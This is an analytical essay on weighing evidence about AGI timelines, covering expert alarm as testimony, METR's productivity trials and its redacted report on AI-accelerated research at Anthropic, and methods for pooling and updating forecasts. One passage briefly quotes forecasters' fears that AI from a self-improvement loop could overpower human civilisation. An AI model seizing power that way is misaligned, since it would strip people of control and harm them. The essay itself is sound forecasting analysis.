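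Memory distorts forecasters' records in both directions. People remember bold claims, especially the ones that failed. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately records the most attention-grabbing predictions, which probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. jessicata found that most of the collected predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warns that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. Surveys that ask everyone the same questions in advance avoid this problem, and their respondents' most common error was to underestimate AI.

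Some of the unresolved questions will better show which group forecasts more accurately. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters expect faster progress here than the experts do, so if AI reaches this milestone early, they would regain some of the trust they lost on the 2022 questions.

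## Expert feelings and formal arguments

In December 2024 Kaj Sotala, who had collected the 95 old AI predictions with Stuart Armstrong, complained on LessWrong about how people defended short timelines. Some said only that they had thought about the question a lot. Others said that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to expect AGI soon, or that short timelines felt right given recent progress. Sotala asked for the strongest arguments that AGI was very close. Most published AI researchers did not expect AGI so soon. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 23 or 92 years away, depending on the wording of the question.

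By November 2026 the feelings had grown stronger. Mother Jones gathered some of the most alarmed statements from the weeks around METR's report. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Even within AI safety, few people expect a catastrophe as soon as May 2027. Cotra expected that AI systems emerging from a self-improvement loop could very easily overpower human civilisation.

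All three have also given reasons, and earlier sections examined several of them. But most readers can't rerun a simulation, and some of the evidence is secret, so they partly rely on how worried well-informed people seem to be. That can be sensible if readers give the worry the right weight.

### A feeling as testimony

A forecaster can treat an expert's alarm as evidence, like a witness's statement. The weight of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the expert would be alarmed if AGI is near divided by the chance that they would be alarmed if it is not.

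Suppose "near" means before the end of 2028, and an expert has a 90% chance of being alarmed if AGI is near and a 50% chance if it isn't, because some experts worry easily. If a reader starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and learns that the expert is alarmed, those odds are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability to 31%.

If the same expert stayed calm, the ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, and the reader's estimate should drop from 20% to 5%. When an expert worries easily, their calm is more informative than their worry.

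The chance that an expert is alarmed when AGI isn't near is harder to estimate, and it depends on who the expert is and how the reader came to hear from them. Each row of the table starts from 20% again.

| What the reader hears | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert is alarmed | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| The expert has private evidence that would probably be calming if AGI were far off | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% |
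| The expert has an even chance of sounding alarmed whatever the evidence | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 24% |
| A journalist quotes the most alarmed of 100 experts | About 100% | 99.4% | 1.01 | 20% |
| Three experts with independent evidence are alarmed | 73% | 12.5% | 5.8 | 59% |
| Three experts who always react alike are alarmed | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 31% |

Private information can make a feeling much more useful as evidence. Staff at AI companies had been saying for months that what they saw inside looked grim. Mowshowitz asks why METR's report then surprised so many readers, since people who had seen such data would be expected to sound alarmed. He changed his own forecast only slightly because he had already taken the insiders' alarm into account. Anyone else who did so should also give the report less than its full weight, since they have already counted some of the same evidence.

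Testimony is usually weaker evidence when the speaker has a financial interest, though the direction of the bias isn't always clear. Anthropic plans to go public in November, in what could be the biggest stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors would presumably pay more for a company whose models will soon do the work of top researchers, but less for one whose models might cause a disaster. Safety nonprofits have an interest too, since donors give more when the danger seems close. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares so that he could criticise the company. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong.

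People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs in AI safety or at an AI company, and journalists then choose whom to quote, so the experts quoted in the press have been selected twice. In the table's fourth row, each of the 100 experts has only a 5% chance of being alarmed if AGI is far away, yet the chance that at least one of them is alarmed is 99.4%. The share of a group that is alarmed is more informative than whether anyone is. At a 2024 workshop on how far away AGI was, 17% of the 138 researchers polled said five years or less and 37% said more than 20. The participants had presumably come because the subject interested them.

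A change of mind is also better evidence than a fixed opinion, because self-selection can explain why someone always expected AGI soon but not why they changed their forecast. During 2025, when progress seemed slower than in his scenario, Kokotajlo moved his median later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again, so his feelings evidently respond to evidence. Mother Jones also mentions people who used to be more sceptical about an intelligence explosion and have partly changed their minds.

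The biggest problem with the alarm of November 2026 is that the people who expressed it shared sources. METR's report was their most influential new evidence, Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. They may well have checked each other's reasoning, but their three opinions can't count as three independent ones. A reader who has already raised a forecast because of METR's report should raise it very little further because of the alarm that the report caused.

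### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, admired how experts made good decisions without seeming to deliberate. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and in 2009 they published two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs people notice reliably indicate what will happen. People must also have had long practice, with quick and clear feedback on whether they were right.

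Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. They could often recognise an infection before a blood test did, because they had seen many babies and soon found out which ones became ill. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as certain where they have no skill.

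Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so nobody has had a chance to learn what the years before it feel like. An expert's sense that AGI is two years away fails both conditions. The same expert may have excellent intuitions about daily work. Someone who runs hundreds of experiments a year learns within days which ideas worked, and can probably tell whether a new model is more useful than the last one.

Readers should therefore give more weight to what insiders have observed than to the dates they infer from it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relates an Anthropic researcher's account that coding up a single idea once took a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI the staff now test far more ideas. The researcher was in a good position to notice this change, but running experiments gives nobody practice at predicting whether it will bring AGI in 2027.

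#### Judgement against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The clinicians did better in at most one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6–16%. Another meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, also found a small advantage for formulas.

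Meehl's formulas were fitted to many past cases with known outcomes. There are no such cases for AGI, so no AGI formula has a comparable record. But formulas have the further advantage of always giving the same answer for the same facts. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual clinicians, and most predicted better than the clinicians themselves, because the formulas left out the clinicians' day-to-day inconsistency.

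AI forecasters have the same inconsistency. One forecaster at Redwood Research recently almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Such a forecaster can write down which facts matter and how much, apply those weights on several days, and average the results. This removes some of the noise, but it won't correct a mistaken view of AI.

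Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose it gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. A formula fitted to his past evenings doesn't account for the broken leg, so a person who knows about it should overrule the formula.

People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI's contribution to research is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, an important fact that trends from earlier years leave out. They may be right, but Meehl warned that experts see exceptions far more often than exceptions occur. A broken leg is easy to verify, and it clearly prevents a trip to the cinema. It is much less certain how much AI is helping at Anthropic or where that will lead, so the evidence justifies adjusting the trend forecast somewhat but not abandoning it.

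### The developers who misjudged their own speed

In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR directly tested people's intuitions about how much AI helps. It recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools.

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had reduced it by 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also predicted a saving, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

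Kahneman and Klein's second condition explains how experienced people could get even the direction wrong. A developer who finishes a task with AI in an hour never finds out how long it would have taken without AI, so years of practice don't help much in judging the difference.

The tools have improved since then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents data from the follow-up trial. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took about 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part and others held back the tasks where AI would have helped most.

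The first trial is no longer a reliable measure of how much AI helps, but it is still good evidence that people can't easily judge this by feel.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic has polled its staff for this kind of feeling. In October 2026, employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and on average they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

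METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey too, in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much people exaggerate. Its developers believed they had saved 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce Anthropic's 12x only to 8x, though people might exaggerate more when they answer casually about a model that excites them.

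Most of the difference between 12x and METR's estimate of about 2x could come from what each number measures. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of their job and no faster at the rest, they would be 1.8 times as fast overall. And researchers who are much faster at everything still have to wait for experiments. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, making them seven times as fast speeds up AI progress by a factor of only 1.6. So the 12x figure could be accurate without contradicting METR. But because so much is unknown about the other causes of the acceleration, a much lower figure could also fit METR's result.

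The change between polls may be more informative than the level. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, that factor cancels out when you divide one poll's result by another's, and the recent doubling is real. The increase since late 2025 is even larger. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes a researcher's comments on an earlier Anthropic survey, in which heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. A rise from a little over 3x to 12x is almost two doublings in less than a year.

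But the surveys questioned different groups in different ways, and people may exaggerate more as they become more impressed. The researcher whom wunan quotes already suspected that the 2025 figures were too high. This matters for the AI Futures Project's forecast because two of its methods start from staff's own estimates. One of these methods extrapolates the growth in those estimates, which is safer than trusting their level only if staff exaggerated to the same degree each time.

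### The chance that an argument is wrong

Sotala did get some arguments in reply. One commenter proposed estimating when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. The commenter then suggested listing the remaining gaps between that AI and one that greatly speeds up AI research, such as handling longer tasks, larger codebases and slower feedback, and estimating how long each would take to close. The commenter thought it quite plausible that AI would be speeding up research substantially by the end of 2028.

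The benchmark part was easy to check, and AI overtook the human experts' score on RE-Bench in 2025. The commenter admitted that the gaps required a lot of judgement. Another reader objected that AI companies improve whatever they can measure, and that the gaps are by definition what nobody measures well. If so, progress on benchmarks is a biased guide to how fast the gaps close.

The formal argument still contained intuitions, but it replaced one vague feeling about AGI with several smaller guesses. Other people could dispute each guess separately, and some of the guesses would prove right or wrong within a year.

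An argument can also be wrong in ways its author hasn't noticed. Toby Ord, the same philosopher who expects AI progress to slow, worked out how to allow for this with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but their formula applies to any forecast:

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

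Suppose a careful argument about compute implies a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and without the argument would put the chance of AGI by then at 25%. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 9%, which is more than four times the argument's estimate.

Most of that 9% comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the calculation hardly changes it. If more work reduced the 2% to 1%, the reader's answer would still be about 8%. If a good review reduced the chance of a flaw from 30% to 10%, the answer would fall to about 4%.

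The formula also applies to arguments for early AGI. If such an argument implies an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, the same reader ends up at about 64%. The chance of a flaw changes the estimate more when the argument's conclusion is more extreme.

#### Where the flaw could be

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Physicists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it released 15. Their theory of nuclear physics was fine, and the error came from their model, which treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert.

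The same division into theory, model and calculation helps in assessing Thomas Kwa's argument that AI at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The theory is standard economics. The disputed part is the model, which makes an assumption about the value of a line of code. Kwa notes that Claude checked the calculation but a second human did not. A reader who gives the theory a 90% chance of being right, the model 60% and the calculation 97% should give the whole argument a 52% chance of being sound.

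These percentages are intuitions too, but the history of similar arguments can inform them. METR had to correct a statistical mistake in its time-horizon estimates. The speed-up that the AI Futures Project now believes happened had less than a 4% chance under the most aggressive version of its model. Both are careful groups that publish their methods and look for their own errors, so a 30% chance of a serious flaw in a new AI forecast doesn't seem high.

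A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, but people often treat the conclusion as false. METR avoided this mistake in its review of Anthropic's February report. It thought Anthropic had failed to show that its models posed a very low risk of automating research catastrophically, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

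### When the author's reputation should matter

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, proposed that "argument screens off authority". An expert's reputation is useful because experts tend to have good reasons. Once readers can see the reasons and judge them, the reputation should add nothing:

P(claim, given the argument and its author) = P(claim, given the argument)

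Jack Clark's forecast is a fairly good case for this principle. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) "reluctantly" gave a 60% or higher chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he said he based this view on publicly available information. Readers can look at the same information, so they shouldn't give his forecast much extra weight because of his job.

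Expert feelings might still add a little. Clark presumably knew a good deal about Anthropic's unpublished results, and if those had clearly contradicted the public evidence, he would probably have given a lower number. His authority counts here only because he knows more than he included in his written argument.

Readers also need the skill to judge an argument. Someone who can't tell whether an economic formula suits AI research has to estimate the chance of a flaw another way, and the author's record is a reasonable place to start. The principle therefore works best for short arguments from public facts and works badly for METR's assessment of Anthropic.

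#### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

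The table shows how unevenly this affects METR's conclusions.

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | They can test the public models, but not the unreleased ones that make a lasting change of pace look likely |
| AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Very little, since this is METR's subjective estimate and it relies partly on removed evidence |
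| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Almost nothing, since Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks |

Suppose a reader would be 90% sure that AI caused most of the acceleration if METR had interpreted the evidence correctly, and 40% sure if it hadn't. A reader who gives METR a 90% chance of being right ends up 85% sure, while one who gives it a 40% chance ends up 60% sure. They have read the same report and differ only in how much they trust METR, so the author's reputation matters here.

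Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

His reason is plausible, because the best evidence that AI speeds up research would show competitors which uses of AI work. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead could give the same reason, so readers can infer little from it about what the missing evidence shows.

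Critics still want more data. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and even Cotra, who found its conclusions alarming, said the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Naam objects that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI's figures show only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. The evidence outsiders can examine more closely therefore supports a smaller acceleration, although the two companies may have progressed differently.

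In one case, an outsider could compare what Anthropic published with what it withheld. METR read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and KSL reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In this case the withheld information pointed to faster progress, but one comparison isn't enough to assume that other withheld information does too.

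#### How far to trust METR

METR's testimony is stronger because the organization takes no payment from AI companies and because, as Mowshowitz notes, its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. A finding that surprises the researchers is less likely to come from wishful thinking.

Other facts weaken it. METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, and METR's new rules would require someone in the same position to withdraw. In May, METR disclosed "strong social ties" between part of its team and people who work at AI companies.

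These ties could have biased METR in either direction. A wish to please Anthropic might have led it to play down the risks, while the fears common in AI safety might have made it too ready to see an acceleration. It is hard to tell which bias is stronger, so they are better reasons to widen the range around METR's estimate than to raise or lower the estimate itself.

Anthropic says it will give six METR staff similar access to its offices and researchers to that of an employee. METR should then be better informed, but the public would still be relying on METR. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also read the removed evidence in confidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusions, without giving competitors the details.

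## Combining the evidence and updating on news

After weighing the arguments and the people who make them, a forecaster still has to choose a probability. Suppose the question is whether TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive by 31 December 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. A reader can build the forecast in five steps.

1. Choose a number for the fast view. Lifland and colleagues gave 35–65%, so take the middle, 50%.
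2. Choose a number for the slowdown view. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, which is about 1.5% a year if we spread it evenly. The news since the spring justifies something higher, say 5%.
3. Decide how much to trust each view. This reader gives the fast view 40% and the slowdown view 60%. Past scores can inform these weights, though the 2022 tournament would shift them by only about 12 points.
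4. Combine the two numbers.
5. Allow for a deliberate slowdown.

There are two common ways to do the fourth step. One is to average the probabilities:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

The other method is to average the log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). They are 0 for 50% and −2.94 for 5%, so the weighted average is −1.77. This corresponds to odds of 0.17, or a probability of about 15%.

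For the last step, suppose there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and only a 2% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 if one happens. The 23% then becomes 17%, and the 15% becomes 11%.

### Why the two averages differ

Log-odds measure how much evidence it takes to get from one probability to another. Going from 5% to 1% is a drop of only four percentage points, but it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about five, enough to move someone from 50% to 16%. If the slowdown view gave 1% instead of 5%, the average of the probabilities would fall only from 23% to 21%, while the result of the log-odds method would fall from 15% to 6%.

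Averaging probabilities makes sense when the two views are rival theories and one of them is right. For example, if there is a 40% chance that AI research can speed itself up enough, and TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time if it can and a 5% chance if it can't, then the overall probability is the weighted average, 23%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when forecasters share a theory and much of the same evidence, but differ because each makes errors in judging how strong that evidence is.

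The dispute over TED-AI is mostly about how AI research works, which is a reason to prefer 23%. But Lifland and colleagues offered their range as an all-things-considered forecast, so it already includes some chance that their theory is wrong. A reader who discounts it further may be counting that chance twice. The gap between 15% and 23% shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

Averaging log-odds separately for each period can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose the fast view gives 50% by the end of 2027, 20% in 2028 and 30% later, while the slowdown view gives 5%, 5% and 90%. With 40% weight on the fast view and 60% on the slowdown view, the pooled figures are 14.6%, 8.9% and 72.7%, which add up to only 96.2%. Pooling the cumulative probability for each date and then taking the differences avoids this problem.

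Averages of probabilities always add up, but new evidence should change the weights as well as the forecasts. Suppose some news is three times as likely if TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't. The fast view's forecast rises from 50% to 75%, and the slowdown view's from 5% to 14%. The old weights would give an average of 38%, but the correct answer is 47%, because the news was more likely under the fast view, whose weight should rise to 55%.

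The table shows how far the answer moves with the weights.

| Weight on the fast view | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 7% |
| 20% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 23% | 15% |
| 60% | 32% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% | 36% |

Each additional ten points of weight on the 50% estimate raises the average probability by 4.5 points. Replacing the 50% with either end of the AI Futures Project's range has a similar effect. The average is 17% with the low end (35%) and 29% with the high end (65%).

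### Pushing the result towards the extremes

Researchers who study forecasting tournaments often push a pooled forecast further from 50%, a step they call extremising. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for it in 2014. First, when a probability is near 0% or 100%, random errors mostly have room to go only towards the middle, so they pull the average towards 50%. Second, each forecaster is cautious because they know only part of what the group knows. If five people each have a different piece of evidence for the same outcome, the group should be more confident than any of its members.

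A common formula raises the pooled odds to a power:

new odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

Ville Satopää and colleagues tested this on geopolitical forecasts, also in 2014, and found that values of *a* above one improved accuracy. Setting *a* to 1.5 lowers the 15% from the log-odds method to about 7%.

That result depends on treating 50% as the neutral point. The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden argue for pushing the combined forecast away from the probability the forecasters would have started with before seeing their evidence. Laplace's rule puts that starting probability at 1.4% for AGI in 2027. Both forecasts are above 1.4%, so the same factor of 1.5 raises 15% to 37%.

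A correction that could give either 7% or 37% isn't much help. Extremising also assumes that the forecasters have different information, but the two camps have read largely the same reports. The method works best for a large group answering many questions, where past results show how far to extremise.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) presents METR's estimate, the AI Futures Project's new forecast and a warning from Paul Christiano one after another. These reasons to expect AGI soon overlap, because the AI Futures Project named METR's report as its biggest single source, and Mowshowitz presents Christiano's new predictions as a response to the same report.

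Anthropic's statements also overlap with the report. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the data, but both were looking at data from Anthropic. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came out of the same visit.

To combine dependent evidence, a reader needs the likelihood ratio of each new item given what the reader already knows:

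ratio for B after A = P(B, given A and the hypothesis) ÷ P(B, given A and not the hypothesis)

Someone who starts at 10% and gives METR's report a likelihood ratio of 3 moves to 25%. If they also give Anthropic's statement and the AI Futures forecast a ratio of 3 each, the combined ratio is 27 and the probability rises to 75%. Once the report is known, more sensible ratios might be 1.1 for the statement and 1.2 for the forecast, since the forecasters added their own analysis. The probability is then 31%.

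The arguments for slow progress also share sources. The columnist Richard Hanania bases his doubts about the steep capability graphs on a chart that Ramez Naam built from AI companies' published figures. Tadepalli takes his low estimate of AI's help from a survey in the same OpenAI publication that supplied Naam's latest task data. These are therefore not three separate findings of slow progress. Google's data are a more independent check, and Tadepalli thinks they look more like OpenAI's results than like METR's picture of Anthropic.

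Agreement between two measurements is weaker evidence of a real change if they could share a fault. Growth in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, suggests that a common measurement artefact could explain both accelerations, because people design benchmarks around the models of the day.

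The 50% in the worked forecast already takes METR's report into account, so a reader who pools the two views and then raises the pooled forecast because of that report counts it twice.

### How far a forecast should move

A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if a forecaster is at 20% and sees a 25% chance of news that would raise their probability to 50%, they must drop to 10% if the news doesn't come, since 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

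This rule applies to the average change in a forecast, and the most likely direction of change can still be obvious. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 will probably lower that number as the months pass. A smaller chance of a large rise balances the likely fall.

In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test for moving too much or too little. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a consistent forecaster:

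expected movement = starting uncertainty − expected final uncertainty

For the forecaster at 20%, the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1², or 0.03. This equals the expected fall in uncertainty, from 0.16 to an average of 0.13 after the news. Someone who goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, up to 50% and back again has accumulated 0.36 of movement but is no less uncertain than at the start. Across many questions, a pattern like that suggests overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin found more movement than expected under the rule in individual forecasts of geopolitical events.

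#### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts to make the test tempting.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI in December 2030 | AGI around January 2035 |
| Before METR's report | SAR around the end of 2028 | SAR around 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

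Both men moved their dates years later and then years earlier. However, the milestone in the table changes halfway down, and SAR should arrive before AGI, so part of the apparent move between January and August comes from the change in milestone.

Medians also exaggerate some changes. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 44% chance by the end of 2028 and adds 2 percentage points for each year after that, the median is the end of 2031. Raising the chance by 2028 by six points makes the median three years earlier. When a year passes without AGI, a forecaster should usually move the median later even if nothing surprising has happened.

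The test needs probabilities for one fixed event, such as arrival by the end of 2028. For Kokotajlo, only the August figure of 50% comes directly from a published forecast. Rough guesses for the other dates might be 55% in April 2025, 35% in January 2026 and 80% in November 2026, ignoring the change of milestone. The movement is then 0.15, and uncertainty has fallen by 0.09. The ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction is about 1.7. It would be 1.4 if the last guess were 90%, and 2.7 if it were 70%.

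That is more movement than the rule predicts on average, but it is very weak evidence of overreaction, because one person's record on one question can exceed the average by chance. The forecaster who started at 20% and received the alarming news also fails the test, with 0.09 of movement and a rise in uncertainty, despite doing everything right. Adding Lifland's record wouldn't help much, because the two men share methods and evidence.

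A better reason for concern is the August model, whose most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a 1.7x speed-up from AI by November. Suppose there was an 80% chance of METR's evidence pointing to a speed-up that large if it was real, and a 15% chance if it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the 4% would still think the speed-up had only an 18% chance of being real. Lifland and colleagues instead looked for faults in their model. That is reasonable if they had good reason to distrust it, but then their August forecasts should have been less confident.

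### Too quickly, or too late?

On 22 November Tadepalli complained that people were updating too quickly and that their updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". Some had written that METR's report made them feel physically ill. If people update a lot on alarming news and hardly at all on reassuring news, their forecasts will become earlier on average, which can't happen if the forecasts are consistent.

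Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had made almost the opposite complaint: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for some time, and he asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain.

To put numbers on his question, suppose a reader would give TED-AI by the end of 2027 a 25% chance if METR found a large acceleration and a 5% chance if it didn't. If the reader was 80% sure in October that METR would find one, their forecast should already have been 21%, and the report should have raised it by only four points. If they instead went from 10% in October to 25% in November, the October forecast made sense only if they thought the finding had a 25% chance. People who moved that far can't consistently say they expected the result.

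So Mowshowitz is right about readers who expected the finding but hadn't acted on it. Much of the benchmark evidence was also public, since Anthropic had already reported a 1.7x acceleration and METR raised that only to 1.9x. His complaint is less fair to people who doubted the company's account and were waiting for an outsider to examine the unreleased models.

Tadepalli's charge is harder to judge, because it can be right to react more to stronger evidence. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The OpenAI survey that points the other way covered 101 research staff, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and asked them a hypothetical question. A smaller reaction to the survey seems right, but someone who shifted their forecast by 15 points after METR's report and not at all after the survey should explain why.

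Both complaints can also apply to the same person, if their estimate was too low in October and too high by mid-November. Mowshowitz himself worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

#### Deciding before the news arrives

Readers can guard against both mistakes by writing down in advance how they would react to new evidence. Anthropic does not seem to have published its promised analysis by early December, so readers can still do this before it appears. The next table shows a made-up example of such a plan, using the 40:60 weights.

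| What Anthropic reports about compute for experiments | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slowdown view | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grew at about the usual rate | 40% | 15% | 34% |
| It grew much faster than usual | 20% | 45% | 15% |
| Anthropic gives no usable figure | 40% | 40% | 23% |

If compute for experiments grew as usual, it can't explain the acceleration, and AI becomes the more likely cause. The three outcomes have overall chances of 25%, 35% and 40%. Weighted by these chances, the new forecasts average 23%, the same as the current forecast. If the average were higher, either the current forecast would be too low or the planned reaction would be too large.

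### News since late November

The most important new evidence comes from OpenAI's newly published perplexity figures, on which lower scores are better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, with a break in February 2026. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

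OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives some idea of what those units mean. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. The company expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new pace and more than three years at the old one.

This looks like acceleration at a second company, which would make METR's findings at Anthropic less likely to be a quirk. But OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The figures also come from a single dataset (OpenAI's own code), and Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities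 index, progress has hardly sped up.

Better prediction doesn't always make a more useful product. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

The perplexity data are therefore only slight evidence that AI research speeds itself up. If we guess that the data are 1.3 times as likely on the fast view as on the slowdown view, the weights on the two views move from 40:60 to about 46:54, and the forecast moves from 23% to 26%.

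Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This makes it harder to argue that AI can't contribute to deep discoveries. But both views expect AI to do best where a computer can check the answer, so the proof does less to distinguish between them than its importance suggests. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 would add about one percentage point to the forecast.

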